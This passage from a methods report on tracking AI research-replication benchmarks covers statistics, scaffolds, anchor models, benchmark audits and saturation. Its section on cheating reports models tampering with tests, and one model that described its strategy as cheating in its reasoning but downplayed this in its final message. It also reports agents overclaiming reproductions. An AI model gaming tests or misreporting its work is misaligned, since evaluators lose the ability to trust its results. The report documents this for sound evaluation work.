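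How much this limit matters depends on the claim. V belongs in the calculation for a claim about papers in general, but not for one about how two models do on these particular papers. In the second case, repeated runs can make the estimate as precise as the budget allows. Repeats are most useful for agents with middling scores. When Nadgir and colleagues ran five Codex CLI agents five more times each, the more accurate agents were also more consistent, as one would expect when accuracy is near 100%.

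Running each of 45 tasks three times gives 45 independent results, each an average of three runs. Treating all 135 runs as independent would make the confidence interval too narrow.

The same mistake is more tempting with PaperBench, whose 8,316 rubric items come from just 20 papers. Items from the same paper tend to succeed or fail together, so the standard error of a 24.4% score is larger than the roughly half a point it would be if every item were independent. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that allowing for questions that share a passage made the standard error about three times as large.

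For PaperBench, the simplest remedy is to treat each paper as one observation. If the scores on the 20 papers have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of their average is 15/√20, or 3.4 points, about seven times the figure for independent items. The published standard error of 0.7 points for o1 must mainly describe variation between repeated runs on the same papers, since scores on different papers are unlikely to be similar enough to produce so small a figure. It suits comparisons on those 20 papers but is far too small for claims about machine learning papers in general.

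### How often scaffolds change the comparison

Changing the scaffold can greatly change scores without distorting the comparison between models. Zhang and colleagues quote HAL results for a small version of SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark. Switching from a specialised scaffold to HAL Generalist lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 68% to 34% and GPT-5 from 46% to 12%. Both lost 34 points, so Sonnet 4.5 led by 22 points in either scaffold. The interaction between model and scaffold was zero, and either scaffold would have worked for comparing these two models.

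Zhang and colleagues argue that, among leading models of similar ability, the choice of scaffold often matters at least as much as the choice of model on long tasks. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that the model matters more across a wide collection of benchmarks, with a range of model effects 5.2 times as large as the range of scaffold effects. Both findings can be true, because a comparison that includes weak models will show larger differences between models. The Harbor analysis also estimates a single effect for each scaffold across all models, so a scaffold that helped Opus 4.5 and hurt Opus 4.1 could look almost neutral.

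METR's results are further evidence that the December gap is unusual. When METR repeatedly resampled its Opus 4.5 results, Claude Code beat METR's simple scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, which is nearly a tie. On CORE-Bench Hard, the same model gained 36 points from Claude Code.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, examined the question across 22 benchmarks, including HAL's results for CORE-Bench Hard. They estimated how well each benchmark's rankings would hold up under new conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete agents, each a fixed pair of model and scaffold, scored between 0.94 and 0.99. Rankings of the models alone scored between 0.15 and 0.84. Their formula for the reliability of a model ranking explains why:

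reliability = M / (M + T/n + S/a + E/(n × a))

M is the variance due to lasting differences between models. T is the variance due to different models being suited to different tasks, S is the same for scaffolds, and E is the remaining noise. The number of tasks is n, and the number of scaffolds is a. Adding tasks shrinks T/n and E/(n × a) but does not change S/a. If S is half as large as M, the reliability of a ranking from one scaffold cannot exceed 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67, however many tasks it uses. With three scaffolds, the limit rises to 0.86. For the benchmarks in the study, even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.1.

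An evaluator with a fixed budget will therefore often learn more from adding a second scaffold than from adding more papers. This also suggests naming the scaffold when reporting results, since a claim about "Opus 4.5 in Claude Code" needs much less evidence than a claim about Opus 4.5 in general.

### Running the comparison

The evaluator should first choose the tasks, budget, grader and reasoning settings that all four results will share. If a setting cannot be the same in both scaffolds, it should at least be the same for both models within each scaffold.

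1. Run the old and the new model in both the old and the new scaffold, several times each if possible.
2. Publish all four scores, with the number of runs, the confidence intervals and the result for each paper.
3. Calculate the model's gain in each scaffold with a paired comparison, and then the interaction.
4. If the two gains are similar, report their average as the model's contribution. If they differ by more than chance can explain, report both and leave the average out.

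Repeated runs are especially important for the third step. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares models and scaffolds on medical tasks, uses them to separate the interaction from variation between runs. The same approach extends to larger grids of models and scaffolds.

The full comparison usually adds only two runs, because the series already contains the old model in the old scaffold and the evaluator was going to run the new model in the new scaffold anyway. For the Sonnet models, the two extra runs (the old model in the new scaffold and the new model in the old one) cost HAL about $158 in total. Two extra runs would cost about $2,400 on RECLAIM and almost $19,000 on PaperBench, so some evaluators will have to skip one of them.

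If the evaluator can do only one extra run, it is usually better to run the old model in the new scaffold. This gives a fair comparison with the new model and a starting point for a series that uses the new scaffold. Running the new model in the old scaffold adds a point to the old series, which is useful mainly if the evaluator doubts the new scaffold. Either way, three results cannot show whether the effect of changing the scaffold depends on the model.

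### Anchor models

A long series may contain a dozen old models, and rerunning all of them in a new scaffold is usually too expensive. The evaluator can instead rerun one or two as *anchor models*, which connect the old scores to the new ones. The safest way to use an anchor is to compare new models with it directly in the new scaffold. Adding the anchor's gain from the new scaffold to the other old models' scores is riskier, because it assumes that they would have gained equally.

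The December results show that this assumption can fail badly. Suppose an evaluator had moved from CORE-Agent to Claude Code with Sonnet 4 as the only anchor. Sonnet 4 gained 13 points, so the evaluator would have expected Opus 4.1 to rise from 51% to about 64%, but it scored 42%. With both models as anchors, the evaluator would have seen that Opus 4.1 fell by 9 points while Sonnet 4 rose, and would have known not to convert the old scores.

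A series therefore needs at least two anchors, preferably from different developers, with scores far enough from 0% and 100% to rise or fall. At least one should be an open-weight model that the evaluator can store, because a developer can withdraw a proprietary model or change it without notice. Hosted open-weight models can change too. Kapoor and colleagues report that the hosting company Together AI began serving a newer version of DeepSeek R1 under the old name on the day the newer version was released. Another service, OpenRouter, could by default route successive calls to differently compressed copies of the same model. Rerunning the anchor in the old scaffold as well can help detect such changes. If its score there differs from the earlier score by more than chance would explain, something besides the scaffold has changed.

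If a developer has announced that it will withdraw a model, the evaluator should run that model in any likely replacement scaffold before then and keep the complete logs. Afterwards, the evaluator can still run the new model in the old scaffold and measure the gain there, but the old scaffold may no longer work. For example, when OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, it dropped an option that many scaffolds relied on, and their developers had to change the code before they could test the new models.

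The evaluator can also use a different model from the old series that is still available. If this model and the withdrawn one both ran in the old scaffold, the difference between their scores there is known, and the available model can be compared with the new model in the new scaffold. Adding the two differences gives an estimate of the new model's total gain over the withdrawn one, but it assumes that the gap between the two old models would have been the same in both scaffolds. The evaluator should label the result as an estimate. If no old model is available and the old scaffold no longer runs, the evaluator should start a new series and leave a gap in the chart where the old one ends.

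## Correcting or replacing the benchmark as models improve

Some faults in a replication benchmark stay hidden until agents are good enough to run into them. The first agents on CORE-Bench often got stuck installing software and never produced an answer, and in those cases an error in the answer key could not affect the score. By the time agents can finish the tasks, older models have already been scored on the faulty version, so the evaluator has to correct the benchmark while keeping new scores comparable with old ones.

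### How regrading added 18 points

CORE-Bench's automatic grader passed Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code on 35 of the 45 tasks, a score of 78%. Nicholas Carlini, who had submitted the scaffold, and the HAL team then checked the grading by hand and found faults in nine tasks, according to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The team judged the agent's answers correct on eight of them. Some of these answers differed from the stored value only by a tiny floating-point error, which the grader rejected because it allowed no variation where the original runs had agreed exactly. Other questions had more than one reasonable reading. The team removed the ninth task because the download link for its dataset no longer worked. After these changes the agent scored 95%, with two failures left.

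These counts are slightly inconsistent. The agent had failed ten tasks, so removing one and accepting eight should leave one failure and a score of 43 out of 44, or 97.7%. The leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives 95.5%, which is 42 out of 44 and matches the two remaining failures. The automatic grader may have already passed the agent on the removed task or on one of the eight regraded tasks, which would explain the difference. Either way, 95.5% is the figure to quote.

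Nine of the 45 tasks were faulty, so an agent that did everything right would probably score only about 80%. Opus 4.5 had almost reached that limit. If an evaluator had kept the original grading, later models would have clustered just below 80%, and the evaluator might have concluded that progress had stopped.

Regrading only one agent makes its score hard to compare with the others. The leaderboard has a corrected score only for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, at 95.5%. That is 33 points above the uncorrected 62.2% for Sonnet 4.5 in the same scaffold, but under the original grading the gap was 16 points. Sonnet 4.5 may have lost points to the same faults, so the corrected gap will be unknown until someone regrades its answers too.

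### The audit of CORE-Bench

In June 2026, Nadgir and colleagues published a much more thorough check. They searched the logs for agents that had failed a task despite doing the work properly, or passed one without doing so. They also looked for answers that an agent could read from files supplied with the code. A language model flagged suspicious runs, and the researchers read every failed or flagged run themselves.

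| Fault | Tasks affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | 1 | The question asks for the highest value on an axis, but the key contains the lowest |
| Unclear or faulty question | 3 | The question asks for the best test accuracy without saying which test dataset |
| Grading error | 7 | A figure shows a rounded value, and the grader rejects the exact value from the output file |
| Unsolvable task | 4 | The code needs a dataset that is no longer online |
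| Shortcut | 20 | The agent can count rows in a supplied table without running the paper's code |

Four tasks had both an error and a shortcut, so 31 of the 45 tasks had at least one fault. The researchers removed 16 of the 31 and edited the other 15, leaving 14 of the original tasks unchanged. They then added ten new tasks to make CORE-Bench v1.1, which has 39. Medicine's share of the tasks rose from 29% to 41%.

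This is a high fault rate for a benchmark whose builders had reproduced every paper by hand. Some of the faults would have been hard to find in advance. In one task, all three of the builders' original runs gave the same answer. After several agents failed it without a visible mistake, the researchers ran the code twice more and found that the answer could vary. The answer to another task depended on whether the code ran in Python 3.6 or 3.12. Faults like this will become more common as software ages, even if nobody edits the benchmark.

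The corrected benchmark, v1.1, still leaves little room for improvement. Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent solved all 39 tasks, and five Codex CLI configurations each solved 38. The corrections changed individual scores in both directions, because more lenient grading raises a score and removing shortcuts tends to lower it. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code scored 77.8% under the original grading, 95.5% after the manual check, and 89.7% on v1.1. The last score comes from a separate run, so chance or different settings may explain part of the difference.

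A high score can also result from developers tuning their agents to a benchmark's peculiarities over many months. To test for this, Nadgir and colleagues built CORE-Bench OOD ("out of distribution"), with ten tasks from engineering, five from physics, two from economics and two from computer science. Twelve configurations of Codex CLI solved 16 to 19 of the 19 tasks. Such high scores in mostly new fields are good evidence that the agents' abilities were not limited to the original benchmark.

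The evidence has two weaknesses. The researchers wrote the original pool of OOD tasks at the same time as CORE-Bench Hard, so the result does not rule out contamination. They also started the Codex CLI runs with 24 tasks, examined the ones that agents failed, and removed five as faulty. Looking for faults only among failures tends to raise scores, because faulty tasks that agents passed stay in. An agent that solved 17 of the final 19 tasks would have scored 71% on the original 24 if it had failed all five removed tasks.

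### Contamination, shortcuts and cheating

Few developers publish their training data, so evidence of *contamination* (a model's exposure to the papers, code or answers during training) is usually indirect. An evaluator can compare a model's scores on papers from before and after its training cutoff, provided the two sets are equally difficult. The evaluator can also ask for the answer without giving the model any code or tools. A correct answer that would be hard to guess is strong evidence of contamination. A wrong answer does not rule it out, because the model may have memorized how to install the software but not the result.

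Contamination usually makes a trend too steep. The usual remedy is to keep the tasks secret, but there is little evidence on how well this works. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 language model benchmarks and found no meaningful difference in saturation between those with public tests and those with private ones. However, only four of the 60 had private tests, and the paper judged saturation by whether the leading models had similar scores, so it could miss contamination that raised all of those scores equally.

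*Shortcuts* are ways to get the scored answer without doing the work. One CORE-Bench question asked for the label of the blue line in a plot, and an agent could guess it because the plotting software assigns colours in a standard order. In 9 of RECLAIM's 268 runs on papers with released code, agents reported a number that came with the authors' files.

To find shortcuts, evaluators have to read the logs of successful runs, which they have less reason to open than those of failed runs. They also have to decide what counts as doing the work. Nadgir and colleagues left a task unchanged if the agent had run only the part of the code that produced the answer, without reproducing the whole paper. That seems right for a benchmark that tests for particular results.

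How shortcuts affect a trend depends on which agents can use them. Nadgir and colleagues argue that earlier agents rarely got far enough to exploit them, in which case shortcuts make progress look faster. This argument is less convincing for the simplest shortcuts. An agent that cannot install a library can still count the rows in a table, and if earlier agents took such shortcuts as often as newer agents, the shortcuts raised the early scores and made the trend flatter.

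Cheating by models, which means breaking the rules of the task or tampering with the test, has become a practical problem for evaluators. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of models released in July, summarises tests by outside organisations. METR detected so much cheating by the largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that it did not consider its measurement of the model's abilities robust. The UK's AI Security Institute saw attempted cheating in 12% of its cybersecurity samples, slightly below the 15% for GPT-5.5, so the rate does not rise with every release.

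An agent's own report is a poor way to detect cheating. The institute also gave GPT-5.6 Sol machine learning tasks with instructions to aim for impossibly good scores. In its reasoning, the model often described its strategy as cheating, but in its final message it played this down or didn't mention it. Evaluators therefore need to see the reasoning as well as the actions, with the same access for every model. In its safety tests, the institute could read the full reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol but not that of the older models. A newer model could then appear to cheat more just because evaluators can see more of its reasoning.

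Agents can badly misreport their results even without intending to deceive. Across RECLAIM's 400 runs, agents claimed 128 reproductions, while the auditor confirmed 73. Scoring by the agents' own claims would have put the weakest agent, MiniMax-M2.7, far ahead of the strongest, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 reproductions and had 10 confirmed, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and had 27 confirmed.

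The evaluator must also choose how to count runs in which the agent cheated. Suppose an agent appears to reproduce 20 of 40 papers but cheated on four of those 20. Its score is 50% if those four count as successes, 40% if they count as failures, and 44% (16 out of 36) if the evaluator leaves them out. Counting them as failures is best for the main series, because the agent did not reproduce those papers. But the agent might have succeeded honestly if it had tried, so 40% may understate its ability. If the evaluator also publishes the number of cheating runs, readers can calculate the other two scores.

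### Repairing a benchmark in the middle of a series

An evaluator who finds a fault in the benchmark should give the corrected benchmark a new version number, regrade every stored run, and publish the old and new scores together. The stored answers are enough for regrading if the repair corrects an answer key or widens a tolerance, and removing a task only requires recalculating the averages. But if the evaluator rewrites a question or adds a task, the older models have never attempted it, so the evaluator has to rerun at least the anchor models. Until those runs are finished, the evaluator can compare models on the tasks that both versions share.

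Suppose last year's model passed 18 of 40 tasks (45%) and this year's passed 28 (70%). An audit finds four tasks with overly strict grading and four with shortcuts. On the strictly graded tasks, the grader had rejected three correct answers from the old model and four from the new one, so the evaluator now counts those as passes. The evaluator then removes the four tasks with shortcuts, of which the old model had passed three and the new model had passed all four.

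| | Last year's model | This year's model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0, 40 tasks | 18 (45%) | 28 (70%) | 25 points |
| Version 1.1, 36 tasks | 18 (50%) | 28 (78%) | 28 points |

Each model passes the same number of tasks as before, but the test is now smaller and fairer. If the evaluator had regraded only the new model, the gain would have appeared to be 33 points.

The evaluator should check successes as carefully as failures, and decide whether a task is faulty before looking at which model benefits. Checking only the newest model's failures will mostly find errors that lowered its score. The December check concentrated on answers the grader had wrongly rejected, while the June audit also examined successes and removed 16 tasks.

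A benchmark can also change without anyone editing it. Kapoor's announcement gives the example of websites that add tests to block automated visitors, which makes tasks that rely on those sites harder. An evaluator can detect such changes by periodically rerunning an anchor model.

### Whether to replace a saturated benchmark

Once the best agents solve nearly every task in a benchmark, researchers usually retire it and build a harder one, because it can no longer show which of those agents is best.

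Akhtar and colleagues give saturation a precise definition. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the models are indistinguishable but far below that ceiling, the researchers call it stagnation, since a new kind of model might still pull ahead. They summarise how tightly the leaders are bunched with an index based on the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅:

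index = exp(−(s₁ − s₅)² / SE²), where SE² = (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n

Here n is the number of tasks, and SE estimates how much the difference between the two scores could vary by chance. Using √n in place of n stops very large benchmarks from dominating the comparison. An index near 1 means the gap between the leaders is small compared with the noise. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which counts as high or very high saturation.

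On CORE-Bench v1.1, the best agent scored 100% and the fifth-best 97.4%, which gives an index of 0.85. The index for CORE-Bench OOD is only moderate, at 0.60, but Nadgir and colleagues consider both sets saturated because the top five agents are statistically indistinguishable on each. These figures depend heavily on the discount for size. The index for v1.1 falls to 0.36 if n replaces √n. Akhtar and colleagues found that this change largely preserved the ranking of their 60 benchmarks, but only 18% stayed in the same category. An evaluator with a few dozen tasks will learn more from reading the remaining failures and asking whether a better agent could have avoided them than from calculating the index.

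Nadgir and colleagues object to retiring benchmarks because a benchmark can measure more than accuracy. On v1.1, GPT-5.3-Codex at medium reasoning effort and GPT-5.4 at high effort both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost roughly 60% less, so a journal with a fixed budget could use it to check about two and a half times as many papers. Scaffolds also still differed on v1.1 after the best scores had converged.

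Repeated runs showed that accurate agents can still be poor judges of their own answers. After each task, the researchers asked five Codex CLI agents how confident they were. The agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%. They were also no better than chance at telling their correct answers from their incorrect ones. Anyone using such an agent on a paper with no known answer couldn't rely on its stated confidence to decide which results to check.

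Five of the researchers also tried to reproduce results from 20 other papers, sometimes with an agent and sometimes without. They took about twice as long without one. This estimate may be biased because they were participants in their own experiment and knew when they had an agent's help, but measuring the time agents save can still be informative after accuracy stops rising.

Cost can still be tracked separately. On the CORE-Bench Hard leaderboard, Opus 4.1 in Claude Code solved 19 tasks for $332, or about $17 per solved task. Opus 4.5 solved 35 for $87, or about $2.50 each. These figures depend on developers' prices and exclude discounts for reused input, but a sevenfold fall in cost per solved task still matters to anyone who wants to use these agents at scale.

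The two positions are compatible. Kapoor announced in December that CORE-Bench was solved, and also co-wrote the June study that argues for keeping it. Evaluators can still use a saturated benchmark to compare the cost and reliability of agents on work they can already do, but not to tell whether agents are learning to do harder work. An evaluator tracking research skill therefore needs a harder benchmark for the main series and can keep the old one as a cheap secondary test.

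It helps to decide in advance when to replace a benchmark. In 2024, the CORE-Bench team set aside a private collection of papers to use once an agent passed 80%. Without such a rule, an evaluator may keep a saturated benchmark too long or drop one because the latest scores are disappointing.

Akhtar and colleagues point out that scores near the ceiling of a valid benchmark can mean that models have mastered the task, so saturation is not necessarily a defect. The CORE-Bench task is to rerun fairly tidy code that finishes within 45 minutes, and the results on v1.1 and the OOD set suggest that the best agents have come close to mastering it.

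### Linking the old benchmark to the new one

The simplest way to link the old benchmark to the new one is to run the same agents on both during a period of *overlap*. The old series then ends and the new one begins with the same models, and later models can be compared directly with them on the new benchmark. Like other anchors, these shared models should score far from 0% and 100%, in this case on both benchmarks. They are easiest to find before the old benchmark saturates, so an evaluator who waits until every leading model scores 97% may have to use older models for the overlap.

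*Yearly renewal*, for which RECLAIM was designed, replaces the papers but keeps the method of construction, which does not guarantee that the sets are equally difficult. For example, the current version of RECLAIM has 12 papers with a budget of 96 H100-hours, and agents reproduced only one of these in 48 attempts, while their success rate on the rest was about 20%. If next year's version had 24 such papers, the average score would fall from 18% to 16% without any change in the agents. The evaluator should therefore keep the number of papers in each tier and budget group the same and run anchor models on both sets.

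With suitable anchors, renewing the benchmark can test for contamination. Suppose one model's training data ends before either set of papers appeared, and its score falls from 30% on the old set to 28% on the new one. A second model, whose training data ends between the two conferences, falls from 45% to 35%. The new papers seem to be slightly harder, which would explain about two points of the second model's fall. The other eight may be because the model had seen the old papers. But with 100 papers in each set and one run per paper, chance alone could produce a difference of this size. The evaluator would need repeated runs or several models of each kind before drawing a conclusion.

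A *statistical link* puts both benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 published and in-house scores. They assume that a model's score depends on its capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D, and a slope a:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

This is an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases, and it is lower for benchmarks that mix easy and hard tasks. To get from a score p back to capability, one can rearrange the formula:

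a(C − D) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose an anchor model scores 88% on the old benchmark and 27% on the new one, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1. On the old benchmark, the model's capability exceeds the difficulty by ln(0.88/0.12), or 1.99. On the new one, the difference is ln(0.27/0.73), or −0.99, so the model's capability falls short of the difficulty by 0.99. The new benchmark is therefore 1.99 + 0.99 = 2.98 units harder.

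A later model scores 50% on the new benchmark, so its capability equals the new difficulty and exceeds the old difficulty by 2.98. Its expected score on the old benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−2.98)) = 0.95, or 95%.

The later model scores 23 points higher than the anchor on the new benchmark but would have scored only 7 points higher on the old one. With 39 tasks, a 7-point gain is about three tasks, which would be hard to distinguish from luck.

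The result depends on the assumption of equal slopes. A score of 50% on the new benchmark would correspond to 92% on the old one if the new benchmark's slope were twice as large, and to 98% if it were half as large. Sampling error in the anchor's score adds more uncertainty. If the anchor's 88% came from 45 tasks, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 75% to 95%, and the converted score could lie between 89% and 98%, even with equal slopes and an exact score on the new benchmark. Estimating the slope takes at least two anchors with different capabilities, and further anchors reduce the noise.

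Evaluators should repair the old benchmark before linking it to a harder one, because its faults also distort the link. The formula assumes that scores can reach 100%, but Ho and colleagues note that errors in a benchmark can impose a lower ceiling. Opus 4.5's original score of 77.8% on CORE-Bench Hard corresponds to a capability 1.25 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and its corrected score of 95.5% corresponds to 3.04 units above. An evaluator who used the uncorrected score to link CORE-Bench to a harder test would be wrong by 1.8 units, more than half the distance between the two benchmarks in the example.

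Ho and colleagues acknowledge another limitation, that one number cannot describe everything a model can do. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the fitted curve predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower, presumably because Anthropic puts more emphasis on coding. A link between a rerunning benchmark and a rebuilding one could have a similar problem if some models are much better at repairing code than at writing it from a paper. Many of the scores also come from different scaffolds, and the researchers suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have done well so far.

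A series with only two benchmarks and a handful of models still needs overlap runs, because they provide the only data for estimating the statistical link. The original scores should remain the main result. Converted scores are useful for plotting a long trend on one chart, and should be labeled as estimates.

### OpenAI's replacement of its self-improvement tests

When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it replaced a set of tests that it used to judge whether a model could substantially speed up AI research. OpenAI said it wanted more realistic tasks that cover a piece of work from start to finish. It also said that scores on one earlier test, Monorepo-Bench, were becoming saturated, and that a review of another, OPQA, had found problems that were impossible to solve under the test conditions. The last two reasons also led to changes in CORE-Bench.

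The new suite has five parts:

- The Internal Research Debugging Evaluation gives the agent 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, which had taken researchers hours or days to fix.
- KernelGen 1P asks it to write fast low-level code for OpenAI's hardware.
- NanoGPT asks it to speed up the training of a small language model.
- PostTrainBench Lite gives it five hours and one GPU to improve an existing model.
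- MLE-Bench Revised contains 72 data science problems.

None of them is a replication benchmark, but the change raises the same issues for a series. OpenAI ran older models on the new tests, which gives the new series a starting point. It reported, for example, that GPT-5.6 Sol found the causes of more bugs than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. But OpenAI did not publish GPT-5.6 scores on Monorepo-Bench or OPQA, so the old series has no new point, and nobody outside the company can use the GPT-5.6 results to estimate a link between the old and new series. Running GPT-5.6 once on each retired test would have helped, even with the tests' known faults.

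MLE-Bench Revised differs substantially from the 2024 version, despite the similar name. OpenAI kept the most informative problems and replaced others with competitions from 2025 and 2026. Agents can now submit up to three solutions and see how each scores on the test data. The final score is a percentile among a set of strong solutions that OpenAI generated with extra computing power. A score of 60% on the revised version is therefore not directly comparable to 60% on the original. If OpenAI later generated a stronger set of reference solutions, the same agent would score lower.

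The scoring rules also affect how soon the new tests will saturate. PostTrainBench Lite gives full marks to any agent that matches an existing reference model, so it cannot measure improvement beyond that point. NanoGPT scores agents by the share of training time they save. The best human solution scores 72%, and an agent that saves more time would score higher. Replication benchmarks are more like PostTrainBench Lite, because an agent cannot raise its score after reproducing the published result. They will therefore need replacing more often than tests that reward improvement on the best known result.

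## Reading the published results across model generations

RECLAIM's first scores date only from September 2026, so any trend has to come from PaperBench and CORE-Bench Hard. Several teams have published scores on these two benchmarks, each with its own scaffold, choice of papers and grader, so many consecutive scores differ in more than the model. Each row in the tables below therefore covers one set of conditions. Readers can usually compare models within a row directly, but need to consider what else changed before comparing across rows.

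### The PaperBench record

Starace and colleagues published the first PaperBench scores in April 2025. Their headline score was 21.0%, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the BasicAgent scaffold, although o1 reached 24.4% with IterativeAgent. They called these results an initial baseline and expected better scaffolds to improve on them. Usage limits on Anthropic's service kept them from testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet as they had wanted, so the first scores came from models slightly behind the best of the time.

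Between July and December 2025, OpenAI then reported PaperBench results in five system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The first was the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), followed by the cards for GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2. The last was the *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of GPT-5.2 specialised for coding. All five use PaperBench's ten-paper subset.

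The cards show the scores in bar charts, and the accompanying text gives only rankings. The scores for GPT-5 (24%), GPT-5.1 (34%) and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (40%) come from commentary on the November card, so the table marks them with an asterisk. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2 Thinking scored one percentage point below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which implies 39%. The last four rows come from Chen and colleagues, who tested the AiScientist scaffold.

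| Group | Date | Scaffold | Papers | Settings | Judge | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | April 2025 | BasicAgent | 20 | 12 hours, web access | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 21.0%, o1 13.2%, DeepSeek-R1 6.0%, GPT-4o 4.1%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 3.2%, o3-mini 2.6% |
| B | April 2025 | IterativeAgent | 20 | 12 hours, web access | o3-mini | o1 24.4%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16.1%, o3-mini 8.5% |
| C | July 2025 | Not stated | 10 | High effort, with and without browsing | Not stated | ChatGPT agent similar to o3 |
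| C | August 2025 | Not stated | 10 | High effort, no browsing | Not stated | GPT-5 Thinking highest of OpenAI's models |
| D | November 2025 | Not stated | 10 | Extra high effort, no browsing | Not stated | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 40%\*, GPT-5.1 34%\*, GPT-5 24%\* |
| C | December 2025 | Not stated | 10 | High effort, no browsing | Not stated | GPT-5.2 Thinking 39% (implied) |
| D | December 2025 | Not stated | 10 | Extra high effort, no browsing | Not stated | GPT-5.2-Codex above GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
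| E | 2026 | BasicAgent | 20 | 24 hours | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5 22.6%, Gemini 3 Flash 19.3% |
| E | 2026 | IterativeAgent | 20 | 24 hours | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5 22.4%, Gemini 3 Flash 20.6% |
| E | 2026 | AiScientist | 20 | 24 hours | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5 33.7% |
| E | 2026 | Codex | 20 | Highest effort | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 29.5% |

Rows within group C share the same papers and effort setting, as do rows within group D. Rows within group E share papers and a judge but use different scaffolds.

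The PaperBench passages in OpenAI's system cards do not name the scaffold, the judge or the time limit. They describe the full benchmark before explaining that OpenAI ran only ten of the papers, so someone copying a score into a chart of PaperBench results could easily miss that it covers only a subset. Taken at face value, GPT-5's 24% is no better than the 24.4% that o1, a model from eight months earlier, scored with the IterativeAgent scaffold. Differences between the two tests are a more likely explanation than a lack of progress in OpenAI's models over that time.

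Outsiders could not have copied some of the settings even if they had known them. OpenAI ran its risk evaluations of GPT-5 at a higher verbosity than API users could select, and warned that changes in verbosity can affect scores.

Web access probably matters less. The agents in the April tests could browse, while OpenAI mostly reported results without browsing. OpenAI found that ChatGPT agent scored about the same either way, even though code from the papers is available online. But this may only mean that agents in mid-2025 made little use of what they could find.

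### How much of the rise from 24% to 40% came from the model

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 16 points higher than GPT-5, which OpenAI had released only three months earlier. Chance is unlikely to explain a gain of this size. For o1 in IterativeAgent, Starace and colleagues report a standard error of 0.7 points from three runs on each of 20 papers. This implies that a single run on one paper typically varied by about 0.7 × √60, or 5.4 points. If newer agents vary as much, and OpenAI ran each of the ten papers once, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two models is about

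1.96 × 5.4 × √(2/10) = 4.7 points

The real margin may be wider, because o1's runs on one paper differed by as much as 35 points. A difference of 16 points is still far larger than the margin, but the one-point gap between GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is well within it. The margin also applies only to these ten papers. OpenAI acknowledges its confidence intervals can be too narrow on small sets of tasks, because they don't fully account for differences in difficulty between tasks.

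It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from the model. OpenAI ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at extra high reasoning effort but had used high effort for its August test of GPT-5. The November card does not specify whether GPT-5's 24% came from a new run or the earlier one. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max can also use compaction, which lets it continue a job across several context windows, but only in a scaffold that supports it. OpenAI allowed up to ten context windows in its cybersecurity tests but did not state how many it allowed on PaperBench.

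Some evidence suggests that neither compaction nor effort mattered much. METR tried a scaffold with compaction on its own tasks and, in the time available, found no significant improvement over its usual one. GPT-5.2 Thinking also came within a point of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on PaperBench at a lower effort setting, and apparently without compaction, since OpenAI mentions compaction as a difference between the two models when reporting their scores on a test of web vulnerabilities. The PaperBench comparison isn't conclusive, because GPT-5.2 Thinking may have been a better model that made up for both disadvantages.

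GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Thinking make a cleaner comparison because OpenAI ran both at high effort without browsing. The score rose about 15 points between them in four months. This assumes that OpenAI kept the same scaffold and judge, and that GPT-5 scored the same 24% in August as in the November chart.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex are another reasonable pair to compare, since both ran at extra high effort and can use compaction. GPT-5.2-Codex scored higher on PaperBench, but this improvement at rebuilding papers did not carry over to two other tests of research engineering. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2-Codex did worse on 30 data science competitions from MLE-bench. The two models were level on OpenAI-Proof Q&A (OPQA), in which models try to identify the causes of 20 problems that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day.

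The rise to 40% also may not mean that agents had begun to match published results, because the cards do not break the score down by type of requirement. In the April 2025 experiments, the agents' final scripts had up to 12 hours to run but finished in 5.5 minutes on average, which suggests that most agents had attempted few substantial experiments. o1 earned 43.3% of the credit for code and 4.5% for execution. Its overall score was 24.4%, so code must account for a little over half of the total weight. The best human attempts on three of the papers earned 72.4% of the credit for code. An agent that matched that on every paper would score close to 40% overall, even if its experiments went no better than o1's.

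### Where OpenAI's series stops

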